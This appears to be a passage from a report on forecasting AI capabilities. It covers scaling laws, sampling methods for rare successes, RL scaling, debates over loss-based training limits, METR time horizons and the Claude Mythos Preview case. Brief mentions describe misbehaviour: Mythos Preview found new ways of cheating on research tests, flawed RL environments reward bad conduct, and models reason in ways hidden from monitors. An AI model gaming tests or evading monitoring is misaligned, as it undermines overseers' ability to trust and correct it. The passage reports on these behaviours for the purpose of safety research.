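The runs that scored near zero on MMLU had failed to answer in the multiple-choice format, so the split is less dramatic than it sounds. Resetting a few layers is also a poor substitute for training a model from scratch. However, in the 2026 experiments by Baherwani's team, the timing of jumps also varied between runs trained from scratch. If frontier models behave similarly, one harmless run is weaker evidence than it seems that a second run with the same recipe will be harmless too.

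### Counting rare successes

The sampling method that Hu and colleagues developed, PassUntil, looks for abilities that are present but too weak for an ordinary test to register:

1. Give a model the same problem again and again, and check every answer automatically.
2. Stop after one or two successes, or after 100,000 attempts.
3. Divide the number of successes by the number of attempts to estimate the pass rate.
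4. Do this for several model sizes, fit the law for the pass rate given earlier, and extend it to a larger model.

Suppose the logarithm of the pass rate halves with every tenfold increase in size. If a model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, the next three models, each ten times larger than the last, would succeed 1, 10 and 32 per cent of the time. The first model would almost certainly score zero on an ordinary test with a hundred questions.

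The team trained two series of models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters and forecast the pass rates of a 2.4-billion-parameter model in each series.

| Test | Actual pass rate | Forecast | Error relative to actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming), first series | 5.990% | 5.987% | 0.05% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.279% | 4.402% | 2.9% |
| Date Understanding | 0.346% | 0.352% | 1.7% |
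| Emoji Movie (naming a film from emojis) | 0.261% | 0.311% | 19% |

For these forecasts they fitted each question separately, using the loss on the correct answer for questions the small models almost never solved. A simpler fit to the average was off by 9 to 21 per cent. The target model was only 1.6 times the size of the largest model in the fit and used about 2.6 times its compute.

PassUntil was less useful for eight tasks in which a model must follow unusual patterns. On five of them, performance accelerated, so the standard law's forecasts would eventually have been too low. On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts. The team fitted these curves after the fact rather than trying to forecast them. The method also doesn't suit multiple-choice questions, because lucky guesses hide the small differences it is meant to measure.

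### Making the threshold appear sooner

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, worked with models that showed no ability at all. They found that fine-tuning on examples of the task makes the ability appear in weaker models, and that more examples make it appear in weaker models still. They turned this into a forecast in four steps:

1. Take checkpoints that all perform at chance, and fine-tune each on several different amounts of task data.
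2. For each amount D, find the pretraining loss E at which performance begins to rise.
3. Fit E = k·(log D)^α + C, where k, α and C are constants.
4. Reduce D to the handful of examples that a user would put in a prompt. The resulting E is the loss at which the ability should appear without fine-tuning.

Suppose α is 1 and the ability appears at a loss of 2.4 with 8,000 examples, 2.3 with 1,000 and 2.2 with 125. With five examples, the formula puts the threshold at about 2.05. A forecast of pretraining loss would then show how large a model has to be to reach that loss.

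Snell and colleagues based their forecast on checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model and checked it against versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They could forecast 4.3 times ahead in compute on MMLU, 3.9 times on GSM8K, 2.3 times on CoLA (a test of grammar) and 1.9 times on CommonsenseQA. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's programming skill covered a thousandfold increase in compute, but only for problems its small models sometimes solved.

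They counted a forecast as successful if it came within 0.1 of the true threshold in loss, which is quite generous. In a separate experiment, they predicted that the Llama 2 series would begin to solve a hard set of programming problems at a loss 0.15 below that of its 70-billion-parameter model. They calculated that this would take about 325 billion parameters, with a plausible range of 250 to 500 billion. At that scale, an error of 0.1 in the loss could change the required size by more than a factor of two. Nobody can check this forecast, because Meta did not train a larger Llama 2.

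### Estimating from fewer attempts

Measuring rare successes takes many attempts. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) use fewer attempts to predict the share of problems that a model will solve at least once in k attempts. If the chance of success on one attempt is p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

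Calculating this share requires knowing how p varies between problems, not just its average. If a model solves every problem 10 per cent of the time, it will solve 99.5 per cent of them within 50 attempts. If it solves half the problems 20 per cent of the time and the other half never, its average is the same, but it will never solve more than half of them. Kazdan and colleagues therefore estimate this variation. They direct each new attempt at the problem with the fewest successes so far, fit a flexible curve called a beta distribution to the results, and use it to calculate the share solved for any k.

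They tested this on programming, mathematics and harmful requests, using 10,000 recorded attempts per problem to establish the true results. They used between one and a hundred attempts per problem to forecast results for up to 1,000 attempts, usually more accurately than earlier methods did. One earlier method sometimes predicted success rates above 100 per cent. They could not check success rates below one in 10,000. The method also assumes that attempts are independent, so it does not cover an attacker who learns from each failure.

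This forecast applies only to more attempts by the same model, not to a larger model. The method could reduce the compute needed for PassUntil's measurements, though Kazdan's team did not test that combination. A later section covers the forecasting method's use for rare harmful behaviour among millions of users.

### Knowing what to look for

These distances are short compared with some real scaling steps. If a developer plans to use ten times more compute, a method that predicts four times ahead can miss an ability that appears near the end. Snell's method works on checkpoints from a single run, so the developer could repeat it during training, and a warning a quarter of the way through would still leave time to stop. *Hinted Scaling Laws* used graded hints to predict a thousandfold ahead, but its method requires a correct solution for every problem.

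Each method also requires the developer to choose the ability in advance. PassUntil and Kazdan's method need a set of problems and a reliable way to check the answers. Snell's also needs training examples, often at least a few hundred, and it may work less well for agents that have to combine many skills. Berti and colleagues describe another approach that uses simpler proxy tasks to predict a harder one, but someone still has to know the harder task to choose the proxies. A developer can meet these requirements for a known danger such as writing malicious code, but can't write test problems for a kind of attack that nobody has thought of.

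Michaud and colleagues tried to find skills without naming them first. They took 10,000 tokens that their smallest model predicted correctly and grouped those that seemed to depend on the same parameters. Many groups matched a recognisable skill, such as continuing a numbered list. But the method required too much computation for large models, and it could find only skills that the model already had.

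## When the training method changes between steps

Nearly all of these forecasts compared models that one team had made in much the same way. OpenAI's small runs used GPT-4's training method, and Snell's team extrapolated from checkpoints of a single model. A scaling law depends on this consistency. Hoffmann's formula has variables only for model size and the amount of data, and its five constants reflect everything else that affects the loss, such as the choice of text and the design of the network. If a developer changes any of it, the old constants no longer apply.

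A developer that changes its pretraining can train a new set of small models and fit the constants again. Changes after pretraining are a bigger problem for premise 4, that the developer makes the next model in the same way as the models it studied. The formula describes the base model, so it has no term for reinforcement learning, tools or longer reasoning.

### Several changes at once

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, describes pretraining as giving a model knowledge, post-training as letting it draw on that knowledge, and the harness as letting it put the knowledge to use. The harness is the software that connects a model to tools and runs it as an agent.

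Developers have been changing how they train and run their models. OpenAI used about ten times more compute for reinforcement learning on o3 than on its predecessor. Models also reason for longer before they answer, and in No Priors' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (2026), OpenAI's Noam Brown criticises the usual tables of benchmark results for ignoring how long a model is allowed to think. The pretraining data keeps changing too, and Raschka expects some future gains to come from unglamorous work such as deciding how much code to include.

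When several ingredients change together, a developer may not be able to tell from earlier models what each one contributes. Suppose a developer's last few models each had ten times the pretraining compute and ten times the RL compute of the one before, and each gained 10 points on some measure of capability. The next model will have 100 times the RL compute and no extra pretraining. It will gain nothing if the past gains came entirely from pretraining, but 20 points if they came entirely from RL and the pattern holds. The earlier models fit both explanations equally well. The developer can separate the two effects by running smaller experiments that vary one ingredient at a time, but outsiders usually see only the finished models.

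The arrival of reasoning models shows how large the resulting error can be. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score per model, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by 6 points a year among non-reasoning models and by 14 a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Extending the slower trend from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, would have given a top score of about 137 in August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, scored about 13 points higher.

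The change didn't reach every company at once. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short comments begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, but Anthropic's only in late 2025. The blogger suspects that large-scale RL on reasoning caused both accelerations, though others attribute Anthropic's to help from AI coding agents. If the blogger is right, OpenAI's models showed signs of the change before it reached Anthropic, but Anthropic's own past models didn't.

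### GPT-4o and o3

OpenAI's step from GPT-4o to o3 is the clearest case of a large gain in capability without a matching fall in loss. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that the two models had roughly equal pretraining losses but capability scores of 127 and 149 on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index, and that much of the gain came from RL. 机器之心 gives the figures for these and other models. OpenAI measured loss on its own private code, so the losses are comparable only within each company.

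| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but scored 12 points below o3. Anthropic's internal model from August also has a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but scored slightly lower.

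A forecaster using only GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 would have predicted a score of about 128 for o3, which was 21 points too low. Between those two models, loss fell by 0.028 and the score rose by 10 points, but o3's loss was just 0.002 below GPT-4o's. However, o1 was already available, and its score of 142.5 strongly suggested that reasoning models followed a different pattern. Earlier models were informative about o3 if the forecaster chose ones trained in a similar way.

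On Epoch AI's public index, GPT-4o scores 128.8 and o3 scores 147.1. Measurement error can't explain the gap, because their 90 per cent confidence intervals are far apart. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on the same base model as V3 and released it less than a month after V3. V3 scores 133.1 on the index and R1 scores 139.7, though a perfect forecast of the base model's loss would have been the same for both.

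### Pachocki's case for limits on loss

Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures in November 2026 to support a proposal for the whole industry. His premise is that surprising new capabilities come mainly from progress in pretraining. Loss therefore seems to him the best common measure of how far a developer has got. 机器之心 lists four advantages that he sees in it:

- It summarises a wide range of abilities in one number.
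- It doesn't reach a maximum as quickly as benchmark scores do.
- It can give warning of abilities that nobody has yet tested for.
- Developers can measure it before they begin RL, which may bring risks of its own.

He supports this with a rough history of what came with each level of loss. According to Cornelißen's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), fluent conversation arrived with GPT-3.5, at a loss of about 0.99. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68. He doesn't know what they will be, and says OpenAI may not be testing for them.

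OpenAI's unreleased November model was already close to that range, with a loss of 0.732. If loss keeps falling by 0.156 a year, the 2026 rate that Cotra and Denain calculated, OpenAI will reach 0.70 about two and a half months after that model and 0.68 after about four.

Under OpenAI's proposal, quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), developers would have to make some concrete advance in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour before crossing the first common limit. This could be a successor to today's practice of checking what a model writes in its reasoning. They would then set the next limit.

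The history is a weak basis for choosing the level of the limit. It matches abilities to losses after the fact, and OpenAI's later models differ from GPT-4 in more than their loss. If the model at 0.76 also had much more RL than its predecessors, its mathematics may owe as much to that. Loss and capability have also moved at different speeds. 机器之心 reports METR's finding that ECI did not accelerate nearly as much in 2026 as the fall in OpenAI's loss. (Since neither scale has natural units, this doesn't prove that the fall in loss was unimportant, but it does make the conversion from one to the other unreliable.)

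Loss per token is also hard to compare between companies, because each splits text into tokens in its own way. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two equally good models have a total loss of 90 on the same passage. If one company splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69, and a limit of 0.70 would stop only the second company. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this difference. OpenAI staff replied that such an adjustment isn't hard and that they weren't yet proposing a specific rule.

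### Kaplan's objections

Twelve days later, Kaplan, who had also led the 2020 study of scaling laws, responded by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. The loss falls from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.225 for the company's strongest internal model in November 2026. He calls loss an excellent research tool that developers can use to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

He also considers it a much better guide to capability than training compute, because training algorithms have improved quickly. He thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ operations in any one training run. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on frontier AI, use that figure as their threshold. Since June 2026, Anthropic has been asking for a threshold ten times lower.

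Kaplan sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. The most basic is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning (RL). *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网科技, includes his example that a falling limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. This is a strong objection to a limit based on loss alone. It is weaker against Pachocki's proposal, which allows for other measurements, though Pachocki hasn't specified them.

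Developers could also make their loss look worse without necessarily weakening the final product. They could postpone the usual final reduction in the learning rate until after the official measurement, add a second training objective, or format the evaluation text slightly differently from the training text. Customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss. To get a misleadingly low score on a capability index, a developer would have to sell a worse model or lie about the results, which auditors would find easier to detect. Davidmanheim accepts that deliberately manipulating the loss would be easy, but thinks that most other plausible measures are easier to game.

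Kaplan still worries that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards heavier RL on smaller base models, or even towards moving ordinary next-token prediction into the RL stage. He thinks this could be more dangerous. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of RL environments, which are sets of automatically scored tasks, and a scoring mistake in even one can reward bad behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

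He supports this with an automated audit of four Claude models that entered post-training at about the same time. On its scale for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. The models with stronger pretraining did better. Kaplan calls this result preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise it was being tested. The comparison also varied the strength of pretraining, so it doesn't directly test whether more RL makes behaviour worse.

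OpenAI has the opposite worry, that models with stronger pretraining will do more of their reasoning without writing it down, where monitors can't see it. Kaplan accepts that there is evidence for this. OpenAI found that its models can do more tasks without written reasoning as their loss falls, and Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier Claude models at controlling what it writes when asked to. But Kaplan expects better pretraining to improve the monitoring models too, and concludes that restricting only pretraining would carry the greater risk.

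### What Kaplan would measure instead

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and track three other things alongside it:

1. the finished model's overall capability, on an index such as ECI
2. its ability to evade monitoring, in tests designed for the purpose
3. how much AI is speeding up AI research, and how far humans remain involved.

He would combine these measurements with two safeguards. Outside evaluators with access similar to employees' would test models inside the company, including unreleased ones. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to this. Developers would also wait a period after training a new frontier model before using it for research on more capable AI, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed.

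These measurements are more complete than loss alone, but much of the data is available only once the model exists. A developer knows the loss before RL begins but has to wait until RL ends for the capability score. The index is also an average, so it could hide a jump in one dangerous ability. Kaplan's proposal therefore depends more on examining the next model before anyone uses it than on predicting what it will be like.

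In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman objects that neither set of measurements would stop developers from improving their methods while they wait at a limit. He prefers limits on compute or delays before deployment. If he is right, the first model after a pause could be a larger step than any before it, and earlier models would be a poorer guide to it.

### Scaling laws for reinforcement learning

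The gains from RL would be less of a problem for forecasters if they followed a law of their own. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, looked for one in a study that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single graphics chip). They found that an S-shaped curve fitted the results more reliably than a power law:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

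R is the pass rate and C is the compute spent on RL. R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling the model approaches with unlimited compute, and C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain. B controls how steeply the curve rises.

The researchers checked the model every 100 training steps on 1,000 problems kept out of training, with 16 attempts at each. They began fitting the curve after about 1,500 GPU-hours, then extrapolated it to longer runs. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, reports that the curve was also S-shaped for larger models and for joint training on mathematics and code. In one comparison, a much larger model overtook one with 8 billion parameters using a sixth of the RL compute. The curve's constants therefore depend on the base model, and a developer that changes its pretraining has to estimate them again.

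The ceiling is hard to estimate from the early part of a run. In the invented example below, two models start at a pass rate of 20 per cent, and B is 1 for both. C_mid is 10,000 GPU-hours for the first model and 15,500 for the second.

| RL compute (GPU-hours) | Pass rate, ceiling of 60% | Pass rate, ceiling of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 23.6% | 23.6% |
| 2,000 | 26.7% | 26.9% |
| 4,000 | 31.4% | 32.3% |
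| 10,000 | 40.0% | 43.5% |
| 100,000 | 56.4% | 71.9% |

Up to 4,000 GPU-hours, the two models differ by less than one percentage point, which measurement noise could easily hide. By 100,000 GPU-hours, the gap is more than 15 points.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that this is a practical problem, because most RL runs end long before the curve flattens. Some researchers therefore use a simpler law, in which the pass rate rises by the same amount with each doubling of compute. That can't continue for ever, since a model that starts at 50 per cent and gains 5 points per doubling would pass 100 per cent after ten doublings. Both laws matched the data almost perfectly within the fitted range. Their forecasts beyond that range were highly reliable up to twice the compute for mathematics and average scores, but varied more for coding and planning.

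A factor of two is small compared with OpenAI's tenfold increase in RL compute before o3. The problems Khatri and colleagues held back were also of the same kind as those used in training. A developer can use their law to predict how much better a model will get at mathematics with more RL on mathematics, but not whether the same training will also make it better at breaking into computer systems.

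### The best score for a given amount of compute

Another approach is to estimate how well a given base model could perform after any post-training, rather than predict the result of one method. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, collected the scores of about 5,000 existing models and tested roughly 2,000 more, covering many kinds of post-training. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted an S-shaped curve relating pretraining compute to the score that 98 per cent of models should not exceed. This upper boundary is more useful for safety than an average, because a developer wants to know what skilled people could get its model to do.

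To test whether the boundary moves over time, they divided models with downloadable weights into four periods ending in March 2025. They fitted the boundary to one period and calculated what share of models in the next period exceeded it. If the share was much more than 2 per cent, the boundary had moved up. The table gives their estimates for a model with 10²⁴ operations of pretraining compute.

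| Benchmark | Best attainable score | Change over time |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 82.8% | Some rise |
| BBH (hard reasoning tasks) | 70.0% | Stable |
| MMLU-Pro (difficult exam questions) | 56.3% | Stable |
| MATH Level 5 (hard competition mathematics) | 53.9% | Clear rise |
| MuSR (reasoning about long stories) | 53.5% | Stable |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.4% | Stable |

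On the four stable benchmarks, the share of later models below the boundary stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98 per cent. In mathematics, later models kept exceeding the boundary, so the scores attainable with the same pretraining compute kept rising.

This is limited evidence that the boundary is stable. Each test looked only one period ahead, and most periods were three months long. Zhang and colleagues also compared models only within the range of compute that both periods covered, so they did not test whether the boundary extends to larger models. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the share of models below the boundary was off by 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. The researchers also warn that a new kind of training could raise the boundary, which would become visible only when new models began to exceed it.

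The boundary rose on the tasks where post-training makes the most difference. Base models already scored close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro, which depends heavily on knowledge, but well below it on MATH and IFEval. Hacking may be more like mathematics, because a program can often check whether an attack worked, which makes hacking suitable for RL. If so, a developer can't safely assume that the best hacking performance anyone has got from a base model of a given size will still be the best next year.

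## The record on frontier models and the case of Claude Mythos Preview

Outsiders can't fit a scaling law to the newest models because the companies that train them publish little about their compute, data or methods. Instead, outsiders score each model, plot the scores against release dates and extend the trend. Most of the public record on frontier models consists of such trends. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was a hard test of them in April 2026.

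### Forecasting by date

Capability indexes such as ECI use item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the test-takers together. In its simplest form, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − d)))

where θ is the model's ability, d is the benchmark's difficulty and a sets how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Suppose d is 150 and a is 0.1. Models with abilities of 140, 150 and 160 would score 27, 50 and 73 per cent. The models don't all have to take the same benchmarks, as long as there is enough overlap to put them on one scale. But a benchmark says little about models far above its level. Abilities of 180 and 190 would give 95 and 98 per cent, a gap that a few faulty questions could hide.

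The other common score is the time horizon. It comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed experts on a set of tasks and defined a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the human working time of the tasks it completes half the time. The usual estimate assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the human time t:

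success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)

H is the horizon, and β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 5 hours and β equal to 1, a model would complete 80 per cent of 75-minute tasks and 20 per cent of 20-hour tasks.

A scaling law describes one training recipe, and a developer can use it to predict a model of any size. A trend over time combines everything that has been improving, including compute, data, post-training and funding, and assumes that the combined pace will continue. Its advantage is that it includes the gains from RL that pretraining loss leaves out. However, it predicts how good the best model will be by a certain date, not what a particular scaling step will produce. If an index normally rises 14 points a year and a new model lands 7 points above the line, forecasters describe the model as six months ahead of trend, but that figure doesn't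 explain why it beat the forecast.

### Two forecasts and what overtook them

In August 2025, shortly after GPT-5's release, Ryan Greenblatt reviewed his expectations in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. He had thought that much more RL and much larger training runs might bring the time horizon to 8 hours by then, but they hadn't. The horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer record. Greenblatt saw somewhat faster progress but no very large jump, even though companies had greatly expanded RL and completed several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's. Even the faster pace could have been a one-time bump from o3.

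He lowered his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25 to about 15 per cent. He expected the horizon to double about every 170 days for the next two years, reaching two weeks around the start of 2028.

His review is good evidence that developers can take large scaling steps and get gradual gains. It was less useful for predicting the next few months. If we count two weeks as 80 working hours, his trend gives a horizon of about 5 hours in early February 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours.

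Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has since joined METR, had made her forecast only weeks earlier, on 14 January 2026. Opus 4.5 then had the longest measured time horizon, at about 5 hours, and the long-run trend pointed to slightly under 20 hours by the end of the year. She guessed 24 hours, with 15 and 40 as her 20th and 80th percentiles. By 5 March she considered this much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*), because one more doubling from Opus 4.6 would reach 24 hours and ten months of the year remained. Her new guess was more than 100 hours, if time horizons that long could still be measured.

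The Opus 4.6 estimate that changed Cotra's mind was very imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's original trend, a doubling every seven months, would have put Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, at about 6.4 hours. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, an analysis of METR's revised estimates, found a doubling about every three and a half months among recent models, which would give 8.2 hours. Both figures lie well inside the interval, so one can't tell from the estimate which trend, if either, Opus 4.6 followed. Cotra relied partly on the raw results. Opus 4.6 solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 tasks that METR thought would take a person more than 8 hours.

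METR was running out of hard tasks. Most of the tasks behind the original trend had taken its human contractors 8 hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report*. Cotra suspects that the measure will also stop making sense for very long tasks, because people can usually divide a month's work into smaller pieces. If so, a model that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to keep working on projects of almost any size, and its time horizon would rise sharply without a comparable change in its skills.

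*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour estimate could mean anything from 5 to 28 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Increasing a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A fast run of doublings may partly mean that models were passing through a range where longer tasks are only slightly harder.

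### Mythos Preview on Anthropic's index

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and decided against general release, largely because of its hacking ability. The accompanying safety report, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), was the first to use AECI, the company's version of the Epoch index. Anthropic calculated AECI from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal.

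Anthropic looked for acceleration using only its models that had set a new high score. It fitted two straight lines to their scores over time, one before a chosen breakpoint and one after, and divided the later slope by the earlier one to get the slope ratio. It tried each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the breakpoint and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3.

The choice of breakpoint can change the ratio substantially, as an invented example shows. Suppose an index has been rising by 15 points a year, and the latest model arrives two months after its predecessor with a score 8 points higher. If the later line covers only that step, it rises at 48 points a year, and the ratio is 3.2. If the breakpoint is one model earlier, the later line also includes an ordinary gain of 3.75 points over three months, which dilutes the latest jump. The line then rises by 11.75 points in five months,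 or about 28 a year, and the ratio falls to 1.9.

Anthropic also had few benchmarks hard enough to measure the model precisely, so its score had large error bars. Another reasonable choice of benchmarks could have made the jump look bigger or smaller. The upward bend persisted in the company's checks, but its size varied widely.

The company needed to know the cause because its safety policy sets a threshold at AI that roughly doubles the pace of AI progress. It concluded that Mythos Preview hadn't crossed it, for four reasons:

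- The people who made the advances behind the model said in interviews that they had done so without significant help from AI.
- The bend reflects the work that went into building Mythos Preview, and so could only implicate earlier models.
- Staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but research also needs compute, and Anthropic calculated that doubling overall progress would take a gain roughly ten times larger.
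- When Anthropic followed up early claims that the model had made major research contributions by itself, the contributions turned out to be smaller or different in kind.

The first is the most direct evidence, but it is also the hardest for outsiders to check because Anthropic kept the details of the research secret. If it is right, the jump came from new methods, and extrapolating from models made with the old methods would have missed it. In that case, premise 4, the assumption that the developer makes the next model in the same way, would have failed.

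*How good is Mythos?*, a more sceptical analysis, appeared about a month later. It points out that Anthropic's chart, which puts Mythos Preview five to seven months ahead of trend, includes only Anthropic's own models. Using public data and Epoch AI's method, which covers all companies, the analysis puts it one or two months ahead, depending on the benchmarks, with a range from one month behind to four and a half months ahead. Even this may be too high, because the trend uses general release dates for other models but the announcement date for Mythos Preview.

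The comparison across companies is better evidence of whether the industry had sped up. Anthropic's chart, where the surprise was larger, is closer to the question of what a developer's own next step will bring.

### Tests that could no longer rule anything out

Anthropic had relied on a set of research tasks as "rule-out" tests. A model that failed them presumably lacked skills it would need to speed up AI research dramatically. One task was to make the code for training a small language model run faster, where a fourfold speed-up corresponds to four to eight hours of expert work. Opus 4.5 achieved 17-fold, Opus 4.6 34-fold and Mythos Preview 52-fold. Since Mythos Preview, like the models just before it, had passed nearly all the thresholds, the tests could no longer show that a model was safely below the danger level. (It also found two new ways of cheating on them, and Anthropic excluded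 those runs.)

Hacking tests had the same problem. Mythos Preview solved each of 35 challenges from Cybench, a set of hacking competition problems, in all ten attempts. This result establishes only a minimum for the model's skill.

Anthropic therefore relied on two weaker kinds of evidence: trends in performance, which it calls noisy and backward-looking, and the impressions of its staff, which it calls subjective. It concluded that Mythos Preview could not replace its researchers mainly because the model didn't seem close to doing so in daily use. For example, when a user asked whether a piece of software accepted two messages in a row, the model gave two confident, contradictory explanations before the user told it to run the test that settled the matter. Of 18 staff surveyed, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Anthropic was less confident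 in its conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

### Exploits and weaknesses

To attack a program, an attacker has to find a weakness and then write an exploit, which is code that uses the weakness to do something the program shouldn't allow. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, into an index like ECI. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

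*How good is Mythos?* had reached almost the opposite conclusion in May. It pooled the cyber tests then available and estimated that Mythos Preview was 0.75 months ahead of trend and GPT-5.5 was 1.36 months ahead. Mythos Preview was almost exactly on trend on Microsoft's CTI-REALM and on CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce known weaknesses in real software. It was also on trend on OSWorld, a test of general computer use.

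Three differences account for much of the disagreement. First, some testers had used an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which Epoch AI found to be very close to GPT-5.5. The version that Anthropic gave to its partners in April was much stronger. Microsoft's result on CTI-REALM came from the early checkpoint, and that benchmark tests defence by having models write rules for detecting attacks. Second, *How good is Mythos?* treats CyberGym as unsaturated and as the strongest evidence against a large jump, whereas Epoch AI suspects that it is essentially saturated, partly because the instructions are unclear. Third, Epoch AI could use two newer and harder benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, on which Mythos Preview did especially well.

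Epoch AI's case seems stronger for exploit writing, though the lower end of its interval, three months, would be a fairly modest surprise. The disagreement is also a reason for caution about forecasts. In May, a careful analyst with the public data could conclude that little unusual had happened, because the tests that would have shown otherwise were missing or saturated. The early checkpoint shows that even a snapshot of the same model can understate the finished model's abilities.

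The evidence on finding weaknesses is less clear. At 21 organisations, recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142 per cent above the 2025 average in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to search with Mythos Preview, and earlier models might have found many of the same weaknesses with as much funding. In curl, a heavily audited piece of networking software, Mythos Preview found one minor weakness and raised four false alarms. The project's lead maintainer saw no sign that the model did better than earlier tools. Epoch AI thinks that previous models were already very good at finding weaknesses.

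If so, attackers had been held back mainly by the difficulty of writing exploits. Progress at finding weaknesses would then have produced few working attacks until exploit writing improved too. This is how the ability to do a task that needs several skills can seem to appear suddenly.

### The two exploits of Opus 4.6

Tests on Firefox gave what may have been the clearest warning. After Anthropic worked with Mozilla, the browser's maker, to find and fix weaknesses in version 147, Opus 4.6 tried to write exploits for them and succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic later turned this into a formal test, with five attempts starting from each of 50 groups of crashes. Mythos Preview succeeded very reliably. Nearly all its successes used the same two bugs, but it could exploit four, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not reliably.

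Anthropic described the early successes publicly in March. It called the exploits "crude" because they worked only in a test environment without the browser's sandbox, a barrier that limits what malicious code can reach. But it treated them as "early signs of AI-enabled exploit development" and urged defenders to find and fix weaknesses faster. That was sound advice, and it was based on successes that a small test would probably have missed. At a success rate of 2 in 300, 50 attempts would have had only a 28 per cent chance of producing any exploits.

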